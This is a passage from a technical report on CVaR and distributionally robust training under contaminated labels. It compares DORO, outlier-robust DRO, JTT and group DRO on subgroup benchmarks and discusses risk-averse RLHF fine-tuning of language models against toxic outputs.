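If the mean of L^(2k) is finite for some larger k, the error for CVaR shrinks faster, in proportion to ε^(1−1/(2k)). The error for χ²-DRO shrinks only in proportion to ε^(1/2−1/(2k)). With a finite fourth moment (k = 2) and ε = 1%, these factors are 0.03 for CVaR and 0.32 for χ²-DRO. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can achieve better rates from contaminated data alone.

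The bound is weak for rare catastrophes. For System A, σ is about 10, so at α = 1% and ε = 1% the bound allows an error of about 201, far more than A's CVaR of 10.99.

### Results on photographs and online comments

Zhai and colleagues also tested DORO on two larger datasets, each with 16 predefined groups. One task is to recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs (162,770 for training), and the other is to recognize toxic comments in CivilComments (269,038 for training). The next table gives test accuracies in percent.

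| | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, average | 69.3 | 68.5 | 69.4 | 67.9 | 69.6 |
| COMPAS, worst group | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| CelebA, average | 95.0 | 82.8 | 92.9 | 83.9 | 82.2 |
| CelebA, worst group | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| CivilComments, average | 92.0 | 89.1 | 90.5 | 90.1 | 90.1 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 65.6 | 67.2 |

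DORO improved worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons with the matching tail objective. The largest gain was on CelebA, where CVaR-DORO ignored only two of the 400 photographs in each batch. CVaR without DORO had a worst-group accuracy of 49.9% there at the same tail fraction of 20%. On CivilComments, the 95% confidence intervals of CVaR-DORO and ERM overlapped, and on COMPAS, the gains over ERM were less than half a percentage point. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy for every method, which gives DORO some advantage because it has one more setting to tune.

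DORO also made training steadier, though less steady than with ERM. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across epochs was 21.5 points for CVaR, 16.8 for CVaR-DORO and 8.6 for ERM.

At α = 20%, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was highest at ε = 0.5% and fell when ε was larger. Zhai and colleagues suggest that about 0.5% of the dataset may be noise, but they did not check the labels. That fraction is about 814 photographs, and the smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387, so a slightly larger ε could discard much of the group that the tail objective was supposed to help.

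All these results also depend on group labels. Accuracy varied so much during training that Zhai and colleagues had to choose which version of each model to keep, and they chose by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, CVaR-DORO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 72.2% to 45.4%, slightly below ERM's 45.8%. Choosing by the lowest CVaR or the lowest DORO value did no better, and ERM had the highest worst-group accuracy under all three of these alternative rules. DORO's advantage on CelebA therefore required group labels, which a tail objective was meant to make unnecessary. Zhai wrote in his 2025 thesis that reweighting and similar heuristics usually do not work as expected when the data distribution changes.

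### Later methods and their error terms

Three later methods have different guarantees, but none has both a guarantee on CVaR and an algorithm that can train a large network.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, start from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into another. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO protects against small changes to inputs, such as measurement error, but a few distant outliers can ruin it. Nietert and colleagues therefore allow a fraction ε of the data to be arbitrary, and also limit how spread out the adversary's distribution may be. Their model's average loss on the clean population exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

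G × (ρ + √(dε))

Here G is the steepness of the best model's loss, ρ is the permitted movement and d is the number of input features. The bound assumes that no feature has a standard deviation above 1. With 100 features and ε = 1%, √(dε) is 1, so contamination can do as much harm as moving every case by one standard deviation of a single feature. A matching lower bound shows that the bound can't be improved in general, although a smaller number can replace d if the best model's loss depends on only a few combinations of features. With suitable loss functions, a standard convex solver can train the model, but the problem has separate variables for every training example. Nietert and colleagues tested the method only on simple regression and classification tasks.

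Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that this approach treats outliers as something that may appear after training. They show that the objective becomes a variant of CVaR as the permitted movement shrinks to zero. It then averages over the worst 1 − ε of the cases and leaves out the lowest losses, although outliers usually have the highest.

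Their own method treats the two problems separately. First, an adversary inspects the training set and replaces a fraction ε of it. Later, the inputs shift by a limited Wasserstein distance. For linear models with losses such as the logistic loss, protecting against the shift is the same as adding a penalty on the size of the parameters to the average loss. The algorithm then minimizes that sum despite the corrupted examples. At each step, it estimates a weighted average of the inputs with a robust method that limits the influence of extreme values. The resulting error is at most a constant times the product of √ε, the spread of the inputs, the steepness of the loss and the size of the best parameters. This bound doesn't grow with the number of features, though the required sample size does.

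This algorithm is efficient, but it works only for linear models. It protects against small changes to cases but not against rare cases becoming common, so it can't replace CVaR when the concern is a rare kind of catastrophe.

The third method estimates CVaR directly. Mulumudi and colleagues apply truncation and median-of-means to the threshold formula, then choose the model and the threshold that minimize the result. If the mean of L^(1+λ) is at most M, and d is now a measure of the models' complexity, the error is roughly

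(1/α) × [(M d log n / n)^(λ/(1+λ)) + (Mε)^(λ/(1+λ))]

The first term shrinks as the sample size n grows, but the second does not. With M = 1, ε = 1% and α = 5%, the second term is 2 when the variance is finite (λ = 1) and 4.3 when λ = 0.5. When λ = 0.5, halving the second term requires reducing the contamination ε to an eighth of its value.

This is the same rate as DORO's, since the two exponents are equal when 2k = 1 + λ. The newer analysis also accounts for the effect of a finite sample, but Mulumudi and colleagues say that the method can't be implemented directly in high dimensions, because it requires comparing candidate models from across the whole parameter range, and the number of candidates grows too quickly with the number of parameters.

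| Method | Error due to contamination | What the guarantee covers | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR-DORO | √ε/α for finite variance | CVaR on clean data | Works with neural networks, but the guarantee is for the exact minimizer |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO | √(dε) | Average loss on clean data | Convex problems of moderate size |
| Li and colleagues | √ε | Loss after small shifts in the inputs | Efficient for linear models |
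| Truncated median-of-means CVaR | √ε/α for finite variance | CVaR on clean data | Low-dimensional problems only |

Li and colleagues point out that DORO's practical algorithm has no error bound of its own, because nobody has shown that its steps approach the exact minimizer. Developers who use DORO to train neural networks therefore have to rely on experiments, such as those on CelebA.

The methods also need information that the developer may not have. DORO requires an ε at least as large as the true contamination rate. Nietert and colleagues prove that matching their best bounds requires knowing, at least approximately, the size of the input changes and either ε or the spread of the clean data.

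### A wrong label or a real catastrophe

All these methods limit the influence of extreme values. The outlier-robust version of Bariletto and colleagues' method also filters out observations that the model fits poorly. This is dangerous when the goal is to prevent rare catastrophes, because a wrong label and a real disaster can have the same loss.

At ε = 1%, DORO excludes the 10,000 cases with the highest losses out of a million. For System A, these are all 100 catastrophes and 9,900 minor errors, while for System B they are 10,000 minor errors.

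| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, all cases | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| CVaR at α = 5%, all cases | 3.00 | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 1%, after trimming 1% | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at α = 5%, after trimming 1% | 0.81 | 1 |

Trimming 1% therefore removes all of System A's catastrophes from the calculation. The two systems tie at α = 1%, and the ranking reverses in favor of A at α = 5%. This is worse than the plain average, which at least counts the catastrophes. Any ε of 0.01% or more removes them all, and the best ε on CelebA was 50 times that threshold.

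A better algorithm can't solve this problem by itself. The proof of DORO's lower bound uses two models. In a version with round numbers, model 1 has a loss of 1,000 in one case out of 10,000 and no loss otherwise, while model 2 always has a loss of 5. If the large losses are real, model 1's CVaR at α = 1% is 10, so model 2 is better by 5. If they come from wrong labels, model 1's true loss is always zero, so model 1 is better by 5. The training data is the same in both cases, so whichever model a learner chooses, its CVaR is 5 higher than the other model's in one of them, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

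The guarantees limit the error when contamination is rare compared with the tail and clean losses are not too extreme. If harm comes from mistakes that are as rare as the contamination and far more severe than ordinary ones, the error the guarantees allow can be larger than the harm.

### Expert review of high-loss cases

Someone has to look at the case itself to tell a wrong label from a catastrophe. A doctor can reread a scan, or an engineer can check whether a sensor was working. Wrong labels concentrate in the tail, which damages tail training but also makes this review efficient. If 2% of labels are wrong and the model is otherwise right, 100 cases drawn from the worst 5% contain about 40 wrong labels, compared with about two in 100 cases drawn at random.

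The losses should come from a model that didn't train on the cases under review, since a network that has memorized a wrong label has a low loss on it. A developer can split the data into five parts and score each part with a model trained on the other four.

The reviewer needs at least three possible verdicts. If the label is wrong, the developer corrects it. If the label is right and a better model could have avoided the error, the case should stay in the tail with its full loss. In the third kind of case, the label is right but nobody could have predicted it from the recorded information, which may be true of many COMPAS cases. Such a case should stay in the data, but giving it 20 times its normal weight would mostly fit the model to chance. Deleting the 1,000 worst COMPAS cases treated all three kinds alike.

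A small amount of review can be enough to rank two systems. Suppose one label in 10,000 wrongly marks a correct output as a catastrophe. Out of a million cases for each system, A appears to have 200 catastrophes, half of them real, and B appears to have 100, none real.

| CVaR at α = 1% | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| With the wrong labels | 20.98 | 10.99 |
| After trimming the 200 highest losses | 1 | 1 |
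| After a perfect review | 10.99 | 1 |
| After a review that is wrong 5% of the time | 10.99 | 1.50 |

Experts would have to examine only 300 of the two million cases, although collecting and labeling all two million would cost far more. Even if the experts misjudged 5% of the real catastrophes and 5% of the false ones, B would still rank well ahead. Trimming uses the same losses without the review and makes the systems look equal.

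Reviewing only high-loss cases misses wrong labels that match the model's output. If an annotator approves a fatal drug dose and the model recommends the same dose, the loss is zero and the case never reaches an expert. To find such errors, experts must also check some low-loss cases, preferably from a recognizable high-risk group such as requests about drug doses.

This is a particular concern when weaker models or less skilled annotators supply the labels, because their mistakes may follow a pattern that the new model can learn. A possible example is CelebA, whose annotators labeled 70% of blond people attractive, compared with 48% of everyone else. Zhai and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the annotators may have preferred blond hair, or found women more attractive and saw more blond women than blond men. A model could learn such a preference and fit the resulting wrong labels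 with low loss, so they would not look like outliers.

Systematic labeling mistakes can even make the correct labels look like outliers. Suppose a weaker model gives the same wrong label to 70% of the cases of a rare type and the right label to the other 30%. A network trained on these labels may learn the wrong answer. The correctly labeled 30% then have the highest losses, and DORO discards them first. An expert who reviewed them would find that the labels were right and the network was wrong, and could have the other 70% relabeled.

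A random check is also the simplest way to estimate the contamination rate that the robust methods require. If experts find 20 wrong labels in 1,000 random cases, the rate is about 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The developer could then set ε near 3% to be safe, but only after having experts confirm the real catastrophes and exempting those cases from trimming.

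## Results on rare subgroups

A low CVaR limits the average loss of every large enough subgroup, so researchers have tested whether CVaR training can make classifiers more accurate on small groups without using group labels. It sometimes does, but the gains are usually small, and methods that use group labels have mostly done better.

### The datasets and their smallest groups

In these tests, researchers divide a dataset into groups, withhold the group labels from some of the training methods, and measure worst-group accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, give these sizes for the training sets:

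| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell water birds from land birds | 4,795 | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Recognize blond hair | 162,770 | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another | 206,175 | 1,521 (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | Recognize toxic comments | 148,304 | 1,003 (0.7%) |
| CheXpert | Recognize chest X-rays with no sign of disease | 167,093 | 506 (0.3%) |
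| MIMIC-CXR | Same as CheXpert | 303,591 | 7,846 (2.6%) |

Several of these datasets contain a misleading pattern. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of water birds appear against water and 95% of land birds against land, so the smallest group is water birds on land. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, a second sentence with a word such as "never" usually contradicts the first, and a model may learn to rely on that word alone. CivilComments groups comments by toxicity and the identity they mention, such as a religion. The X-ray groups combine race, sex and whether the X-ray is clear.

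### Four methods on four datasets

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Nguyen (2022) writes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* that the method can also overfit small groups and requires strong regularization.

The method proposed in *Just Train Twice*, JTT for short, uses a first model's mistakes in place of group labels:

1. Train a model with ERM, but stop early.
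2. List the training examples that this model gets wrong.
3. Train a second model on the same data, with the listed examples repeated many times (100 times for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA).

The first model tends to rely on the misleading pattern, so its mistakes include many examples that break the pattern. Its training has to stop early because a network that fits every example leaves no mistakes to list.

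The researchers compared JTT with ERM, CVaR and group DRO, and used group labels on a validation set to choose the settings. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 72.6 | 96.0 / 75.9 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.6 / 47.2 | 82.5 / 64.4 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
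| MultiNLI | 82.4 / 67.9 | 82.0 / 68.0 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.6 / 57.4 | 92.5 / 60.5 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 17.2 points on CelebA but by at most 3.3 points on the other three datasets. Averaged over the four datasets, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while CVaR closed 21%. The comparison with group DRO is not fully controlled, because the group DRO figures for the first three datasets come from an earlier paper that also adjusted the losses of small groups.

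Out of 10,000 CelebA photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data, about 85 show blond men. CVaR makes about 15 fewer errors on them than ERM, but about 1,310 more errors in total. To justify this, an error on a blond man would have to be about 90 times as bad as any other error. For group DRO, the figure is about nine times.

### Why the tail misses small groups

The guarantee for a subgroup applies in full only if α is no larger than the subgroup's share of the data. *Just Train Twice* tested α = 10%, 20% and 50%, and, for CelebA only, 0.852%, the share of blond men. On Waterbirds and the two text datasets, it therefore never tested a tail as small as the smallest group. The best validation results came from α = 20% on Waterbirds and 50% on both text datasets. At α = 50%, a tail example counts only twice as much as under ERM, so it is not surprising that the results on MultiNLI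 were similar to ERM's.

A smaller tail causes other problems, as it did on CelebA. The tail was 0.852% of each batch of 128 photographs, or about one photograph. Nearly all the weight in a training step therefore went to a single photograph, which may explain why average accuracy fell so far. The tail of the whole training set was also too small to help most blond men. It contained only 13% of them at a time, while JTT's list contained nearly 95%.

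On Waterbirds, CVaR's tail was large enough, but water birds on land made up only 1% to 10% of it, compared with 19% of JTT's list. Their share also fluctuated, and at some points the tail included only 20% of them.

The researchers tested whether these fluctuations matter by letting JTT update its list during training on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, 86.8% with updates every 30, 72.1% with updates every 20, and 77.1% with updates every 10. Frequent updates seem to lower accuracy, but this is one small dataset and the researchers don't know the reason. Wrong labels in the tail are another possible cause of CVaR's poor results.

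In another test, replacing every example on JTT's list with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. The number of examples from each group therefore mattered much more than which examples they were. CVaR selects examples by their loss alone, so it controls the mix of groups only indirectly.

### A larger comparison

Yang and colleagues compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets in a benchmark called SubpopBench, training over 10,000 models. For each algorithm, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then reran the best one with three random seeds. For CVaR, the settings included α, which they varied between 1% and 100%.

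The next table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent. Here group DRO and group balancing, which samples every group equally often, used group labels in training. Yang and colleagues chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set, so these figures are the best each method could do, and a developer should expect lower accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO | Group balancing |
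|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.1 / 69.1 | 89.8 / 75.5 | 88.8 / 72.0 | 88.8 / 78.6 | 89.4 / 77.7 |
| CelebA | 95.1 / 62.6 | 95.2 / 64.1 | 90.4 / 70.0 | 91.4 / 89.0 | 92.0 / 87.4 |
| MultiNLI | 80.9 / 66.8 | 75.1 / 63.0 | 80.9 / 69.1 | 81.1 / 76.0 | 77.2 / 72.3 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 68.7 | 83.3 / 64.3 | 81.8 / 70.6 | 82.2 / 73.3 |
| CheXpert | 86.9 / 50.2 | 66.2 / 57.9 | 73.0 / 61.3 | 78.9 / 74.5 | 79.0 / 75.3 |
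| MIMIC-CXR | 78.2 / 68.9 | 78.3 / 68.6 | 78.1 / 67.3 | 76.9 / 74.4 | 78.1 / 71.9 |

CVaR had higher worst-group accuracy than ERM on four of the six datasets, although the gain on CelebA was smaller than the variation between seeds. Group DRO and group balancing both did better than CVaR on all six.

When no group labels were available for training or model selection, CVaR's advantage disappeared. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 61.2% over nine of the 12 datasets, compared with 62.3% for ERM. It beat ERM on four datasets, by 1.4 to 8.5 points, and trailed on five, by 0.3 to 18.2 points. JTT also averaged 61.2%, and sampling each class equally often averaged 67.0%. These averages omit three datasets whose published figures are inconsistent. For Living17, one of the three, a summary table lists ERM's worst-group accuracy as 28.2%, but the detailed table lists 28.2% as its average accuracy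 and 8.7% as its worst-group accuracy.

CVaR's largest loss, 18.2 points, was on MultiNLI, probably because it produced nearly uniform probabilities, a problem Curi and colleagues had seen on other data. Its average accuracy there was 75.1%, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 41.4%. Subtracting the error from the accuracy suggests an average confidence of about 34%, barely above the 33% of a random guess among three answers. On CivilComments, which has two answers, the same subtraction gives about 51%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

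The accuracies in SubpopBench are not comparable with those in *Just Train Twice*, as the Waterbirds averages show. In *Just Train Twice*, ERM's accuracies on the four groups are 99.3%, 96.3%, 73.3% and 72.6%. Weighting them by each group's share of the training data gives the published average of 97.3%. Weighting them by the test set, which has each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, would give about 86%. This difference in weighting explains why CVaR lowers the average in the first table, which uses the training mix, but raises it in the second, where the rare combinations are common.

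The two studies also searched different training settings. JTT's best learning rate on Waterbirds was 0.00001, with very strong regularization, while Yang and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01. This may be why JTT does much better than CVaR in its own paper but not in SubpopBench.

### How much comes from group labels

CelebA shows how much these methods depend on group labels. The next table gives worst-group accuracies from SubpopBench.

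| Method | No group labels | Group labels for choosing the model | Group labels for training and choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.6 | 57.6 | 62.6 |
| CVaR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 64.1 |
| JTT | 48.3 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| Group DRO | 68.3 | 78.5 | 89.0 |
| Balancing | 74.1 | 82.2 | 87.4 |

In the first two columns, group DRO and balancing treat the two classes, blond and not blond, as the groups. The last column again shows models chosen on the test set. ERM ignores group labels in training, so its 5-point gain in that column comes entirely from the choice of model. Group DRO gains 10.5 points, and about half of that may also come from the choice of model.

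Without group labels, balancing the classes did much better than CVaR on CelebA, because blond men belong to the minority class, blond people. *Just Train Twice* reports that balancing the labels of CivilComments matched group DRO's worst-group accuracy. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) cites further evidence that ERM on class-balanced data can help small groups. Balancing can't help when the classes are already balanced, as in MultiNLI.

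*Just Train Twice* also reports results with settings chosen by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. This change lowered CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA. Both of the lower figures are well below what ERM achieved when its settings were chosen using group labels. However, a small labeled set can be enough. With only 119 labeled validation images, JTT still had a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds, but this fell to 76.0% with half as many.

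Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the model by its accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels. Averaged over all 12 datasets, this gave a worst-group accuracy 2.4 points below the best possible choice, compared with 10.2 points below when choosing by overall accuracy. They conclude that group labels may not be necessary for validation, but this is too optimistic for CVaR on the text datasets. Choosing the model without group labels lowered CVaR's worst-group accuracy from 63.0% to 48.2% on MultiNLI and from 68.7% to 62.9% on CivilComments.

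Validation data can also contain group information without group labels. The Waterbirds validation set, like its test set, shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, so a model that relies on the background does badly on that set, and a developer would notice. If the validation data had the same misleading pattern as the training data, the developer would get no such warning.

In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) propose a method for developers who have group labels on only part of the training data. The method considers every way of assigning the other examples to groups that fits the groups' known sizes, then minimizes the loss under the worst assignment. They argue that training only on high-loss examples wastes much of the data and lowers overall accuracy, as CVaR did on CelebA in *Just Train Twice*.

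### Misleading patterns and scarce examples

Yang and colleagues distinguish four reasons why a group may do badly:

- Spurious correlation: a feature such as the background predicts the label in training but not in the test.
- Class imbalance: some labels are rare.
- Attribute imbalance: some kinds of input are rare, whatever their label.
- Attribute generalization: some kinds of input appear only in the test.

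Existing methods helped with spurious correlations and class imbalance but did little or nothing for attribute imbalance and attribute generalization. To find out why, Yang and colleagues trained the last layer of each network separately from the layers that extract features. Rebalancing the data for the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for spurious correlations and 11.9 for class imbalance. It made no difference for attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for attribute generalization.

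A plausible explanation is that a network trained on Waterbirds learns to recognize both birds and backgrounds, but its last layer relies too much on the background. New weights in that layer can correct this. If a kind of input is merely rare, the network may never have learned the features it needs, and new weights in the last layer can't supply them. Rebalancing the data while the network learned its features raised worst-group accuracy under attribute imbalance by only 1.1 points.

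CVaR's results without group labels fit this explanation fairly well. Three of its four gains were on datasets with spurious correlations: Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift (where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors). The fourth was on CheXpert, where one class is about nine times as common as the other. CVaR lowered performance on both datasets whose test sets contain new kinds of input. It also did badly on MultiNLI, where negation words are much more weakly linked to labels than backgrounds are to birds in Waterbirds. Yang and colleagues measure these links as 0.04 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1.

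### Patient groups in clinical records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used hospital records, which had no artificial misleading pattern. They used one database of 212,140 patients to predict deaths in hospital, stays of at least a week and readmissions within 30 days, and two smaller databases to predict deaths in intensive care. They grouped patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity.

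One study compared ERM trained on all patients with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, selecting models by their performance on the worst group, and several forms of DRO. With few exceptions, none of these did better than ERM overall, on the worst group or on any single group. The study doesn't test CVaR, because its DRO methods used known patient groups and CVaR doesn't, but even methods with this extra information rarely helped.

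The gaps between groups were large enough to leave room for improvement. In the largest database, the ERM model's AUC for predicting deaths in hospital ranged from 0.73 to 0.89 across age groups. (AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived.) Applying DRO to age groups made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

The exceptions were mostly improvements in calibration. Balanced sampling reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.003, and DRO gave a similar improvement for patients aged 75 to 90. Pfohl and colleagues made many comparisons, so a few of these improvements may be due to chance. They conclude that improving performance for particular groups may require more data or less noisy measurements. This fits the SubpopBench results for groups whose only difficulty is scarcity.

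### Larger pretrained models

The main comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and used networks such as ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by 2026 standards. Yang and colleagues also tested how pretraining affects the worst group. Under ERM without group labels, a vision transformer pretrained on 1.2 million labeled images had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% on Waterbirds. Pretraining on 14 million images raised this to 69.9%, and on 3.6 billion Instagram photographs to 82.7%. The last gain is larger than any CVaR achieved on this dataset.

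More pretraining data did not always help. The same kind of network had a worst-group accuracy of 45.2% after pretraining on 2.3 billion image–text pairs. Retraining its last layer on balanced data raised this to 78.4%, so the network had learned the necessary features but used them badly. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under ERM was 14.7% for GPT-2 and 65.6% for BERT.

Yang and colleagues did not include CVaR in these pretraining tests, so the tests don't show whether it would help a large pretrained model. More recent work on reweighting also leaves this open. Stromberg and colleagues derived last-layer weights in 2025, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis published early-stopping experiments in 2026, but both the weights and the experiments depend on knowing which class is rare.

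### Unequal errors and rarer failures

Worst-group accuracy counts every error equally, and improving it can increase the most harmful errors. About 10% of CheXpert X-rays are clear. From the average accuracy and the accuracy on each class in SubpopBench, we can estimate how many errors of each kind a method makes on 10,000 X-rays:

| | ERM | CVaR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 50.2% | 57.9% | 74.5% |
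| Abnormal X-rays called clear | about 860 | about 3,060 | about 1,900 |
| Clear X-rays called abnormal | about 450 | about 320 | about 210 |

ERM is least accurate on clear X-rays, so raising worst-group accuracy here mostly means reducing false alarms. Compared with ERM, CVaR produces about 130 fewer false alarms but misses about 2,200 more abnormal X-rays. If a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, ERM is by far the best of the three, despite having the lowest worst-group accuracy.

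The groups are also much more common than the failures a developer may fear most. The smallest CheXpert group makes up 0.3% of the training data, 30 times the rate of System A's catastrophes. CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men, but a failure that occurs in one case out of 10,000 would appear only about 16 times in a set that size. A set the size of Waterbirds would probably not contain it.

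Errors in these experiments are also much more common than the catastrophic errors this report is about. The highest worst-group accuracy any of these methods achieved on Waterbirds was 91.4%, or about one error in 12 cases. These experiments can't show whether a tail objective would reduce a failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

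## Tail-risk training of language models and reinforcement-learning agents

The classifiers in the subgroup tests used a fixed set of examples, whereas a language model generates its output by randomly sampling one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The same prompt can therefore produce a harmless response one time and a dangerous one the next. The model's losses depend on both the prompt and the sampled response, and they change as training changes the model.

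Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, in which each response receives a reward. The loss is the negative of the reward, so the tail consists of the lowest rewards. In this section, CVaR is the average reward over the worst α fraction of responses, so higher is better.

### Risk-averse fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. The developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on good examples, fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, and then trains the language model to earn high rewards without moving far from the fine-tuned version. If π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the fine-tuned version's, the last stage maximizes the average of

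G = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward and β sets the penalty for moving away.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, changed the last stage so that it trains on the worst responses. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw 128 prompts and let the model write one continuation of each.
2. Score the continuations with the reward model.
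3. Keep those with the lowest scores and discard the rest.
4. Update the model on the continuations that remain, with the usual penalty.

The share of continuations kept in step 3 shrinks during training. The first 30 iterations use all 128, and the share then falls steadily to the chosen α, which was 40% for movie reviews and 20% for toxic comments. For the reviews, it reaches α at iteration 185 of 194, so training uses about 73% of all the continuations and is much less selective than training at α = 40% throughout.

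The models had to continue movie reviews positively, or comments and web text without toxicity. Existing classifiers supplied the rewards, so nobody collected new human feedback. The next table gives average classifier scores from single training runs. "Hard prompts" are those that scored badly before the model added anything.

| | Reviews, GPT-J: all prompts | Reviews, GPT-J: hard prompts | Web text, GPT-2: all prompts | Web text, GPT-2: hard prompts |
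|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | −0.06 | −2.67 | 3.58 | 1.62 |
| RLHF | 1.01 | −1.51 | 4.29 | 2.44 |
| Risk-averse RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 4.58 | 2.83 |

Over three runs with GPT-2, the score on hard prompts rose from 1.69 to 2.06 for toxic comments and from −1.16 to −0.44 for reviews. The review scores varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51, so that gain is less certain.

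Oddly, the average reward improved as well. If ordinary RLHF had found the best possible average reward for a given distance from the starting model, no tail objective could have beaten it at that distance. Risk-averse training may have moved the model further from its starting point. The risk-averse model's perplexity on positive reviews, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for RLHF. Reducing α from 40% to 20% raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 but also raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. A comparison with RLHF under a weaker penalty would show how much of the gain comes from the tail objective.

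The scores on hard prompts average over the model's continuations, much as worst-group accuracy averages over a difficult group, so they also don't measure the worst outputs. A model could score well and still occasionally write something terrible in response to an ordinary prompt.

### What the discarded episodes contain

In reinforcement learning, an agent has to discover good behavior by trying it, and tail training can ignore the episodes in which it succeeds. Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes. In 95 of them it uses its usual strategy and earns between 0 and 5, and in the other five it tries a new one and earns 8. At α = 20%, the tail is the 20 lowest-earning episodes, all of which use the usual strategy. The update makes the agent's behavior in those 20 less likely, but it doesn't use the five episodes that show what works better. It also discards 80% of the data, which wastes 80 hours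 of robot time if each episode takes an hour.

Chaudhary and colleagues took their remedy from *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* by Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), which presents an algorithm called CeSoR. CeSoR starts by training on all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so that the agent can learn successful strategies before it concentrates on failures. It also samples difficult conditions more often and corrects for the oversampling with importance weights. For example, an agent that has already learned to drive can practice mostly on icy roads, and some of its worst episodes will still contain good driving.

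Fine-tuning a language model on positive or non-toxic text before reinforcement learning serves the same purpose, because a model that never produced an acceptable continuation of a hostile comment could not learn from its rewards how to write one.

### One model for many tail fractions

Risk-averse RLHF produces a model for one value of α. A developer who wants a cautious medical assistant and a less cautious writing assistant would have to train two. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead train one model that takes α as an input. The objective is

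maximize the average, over values of α and over prompts x, of CVaR_α[G(x, Y)]

where Y is a random response to x from the model at that α.

The method uses the threshold formula with its signs reversed for rewards. The best threshold η differs between prompts because low rewards are rare for a recipe request but common for a poison request. A small neural network therefore predicts η from the prompt and α. The language model writes 32 responses to each prompt. The threshold rises if fewer than a fraction α of their rewards are at or below it, and falls if more are.

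Apart from the penalty term, the update to the language model gives every response above the threshold η a score of η. A response below the threshold scores η minus its shortfall divided by α, so at α = 10%, a response 0.2 below the threshold scores 2 less than one above it. Responses above the threshold stay in the calculation, but the update doesn't distinguish adequate ones from excellent ones.

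Liu and colleagues make the model depend on α by adding five sets of small adjustments to its attention layers, along with a small network that uses α to set the proportions for mixing them. This adds about 1% to the parameters of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. Writing the desired α into the prompt worked less well.

They trained at α = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested at values in between. For each test prompt, they drew 64 responses, averaged the lowest α fraction of the scores, and then averaged over prompts. The next table gives results for Pythia-70M on a dataset of requests that invite harmful answers and on web text. Higher scores are better on the first dataset, and the figure for web text is a classifier's estimate of the probability of toxicity.

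| | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 46.0% | 40.0% |
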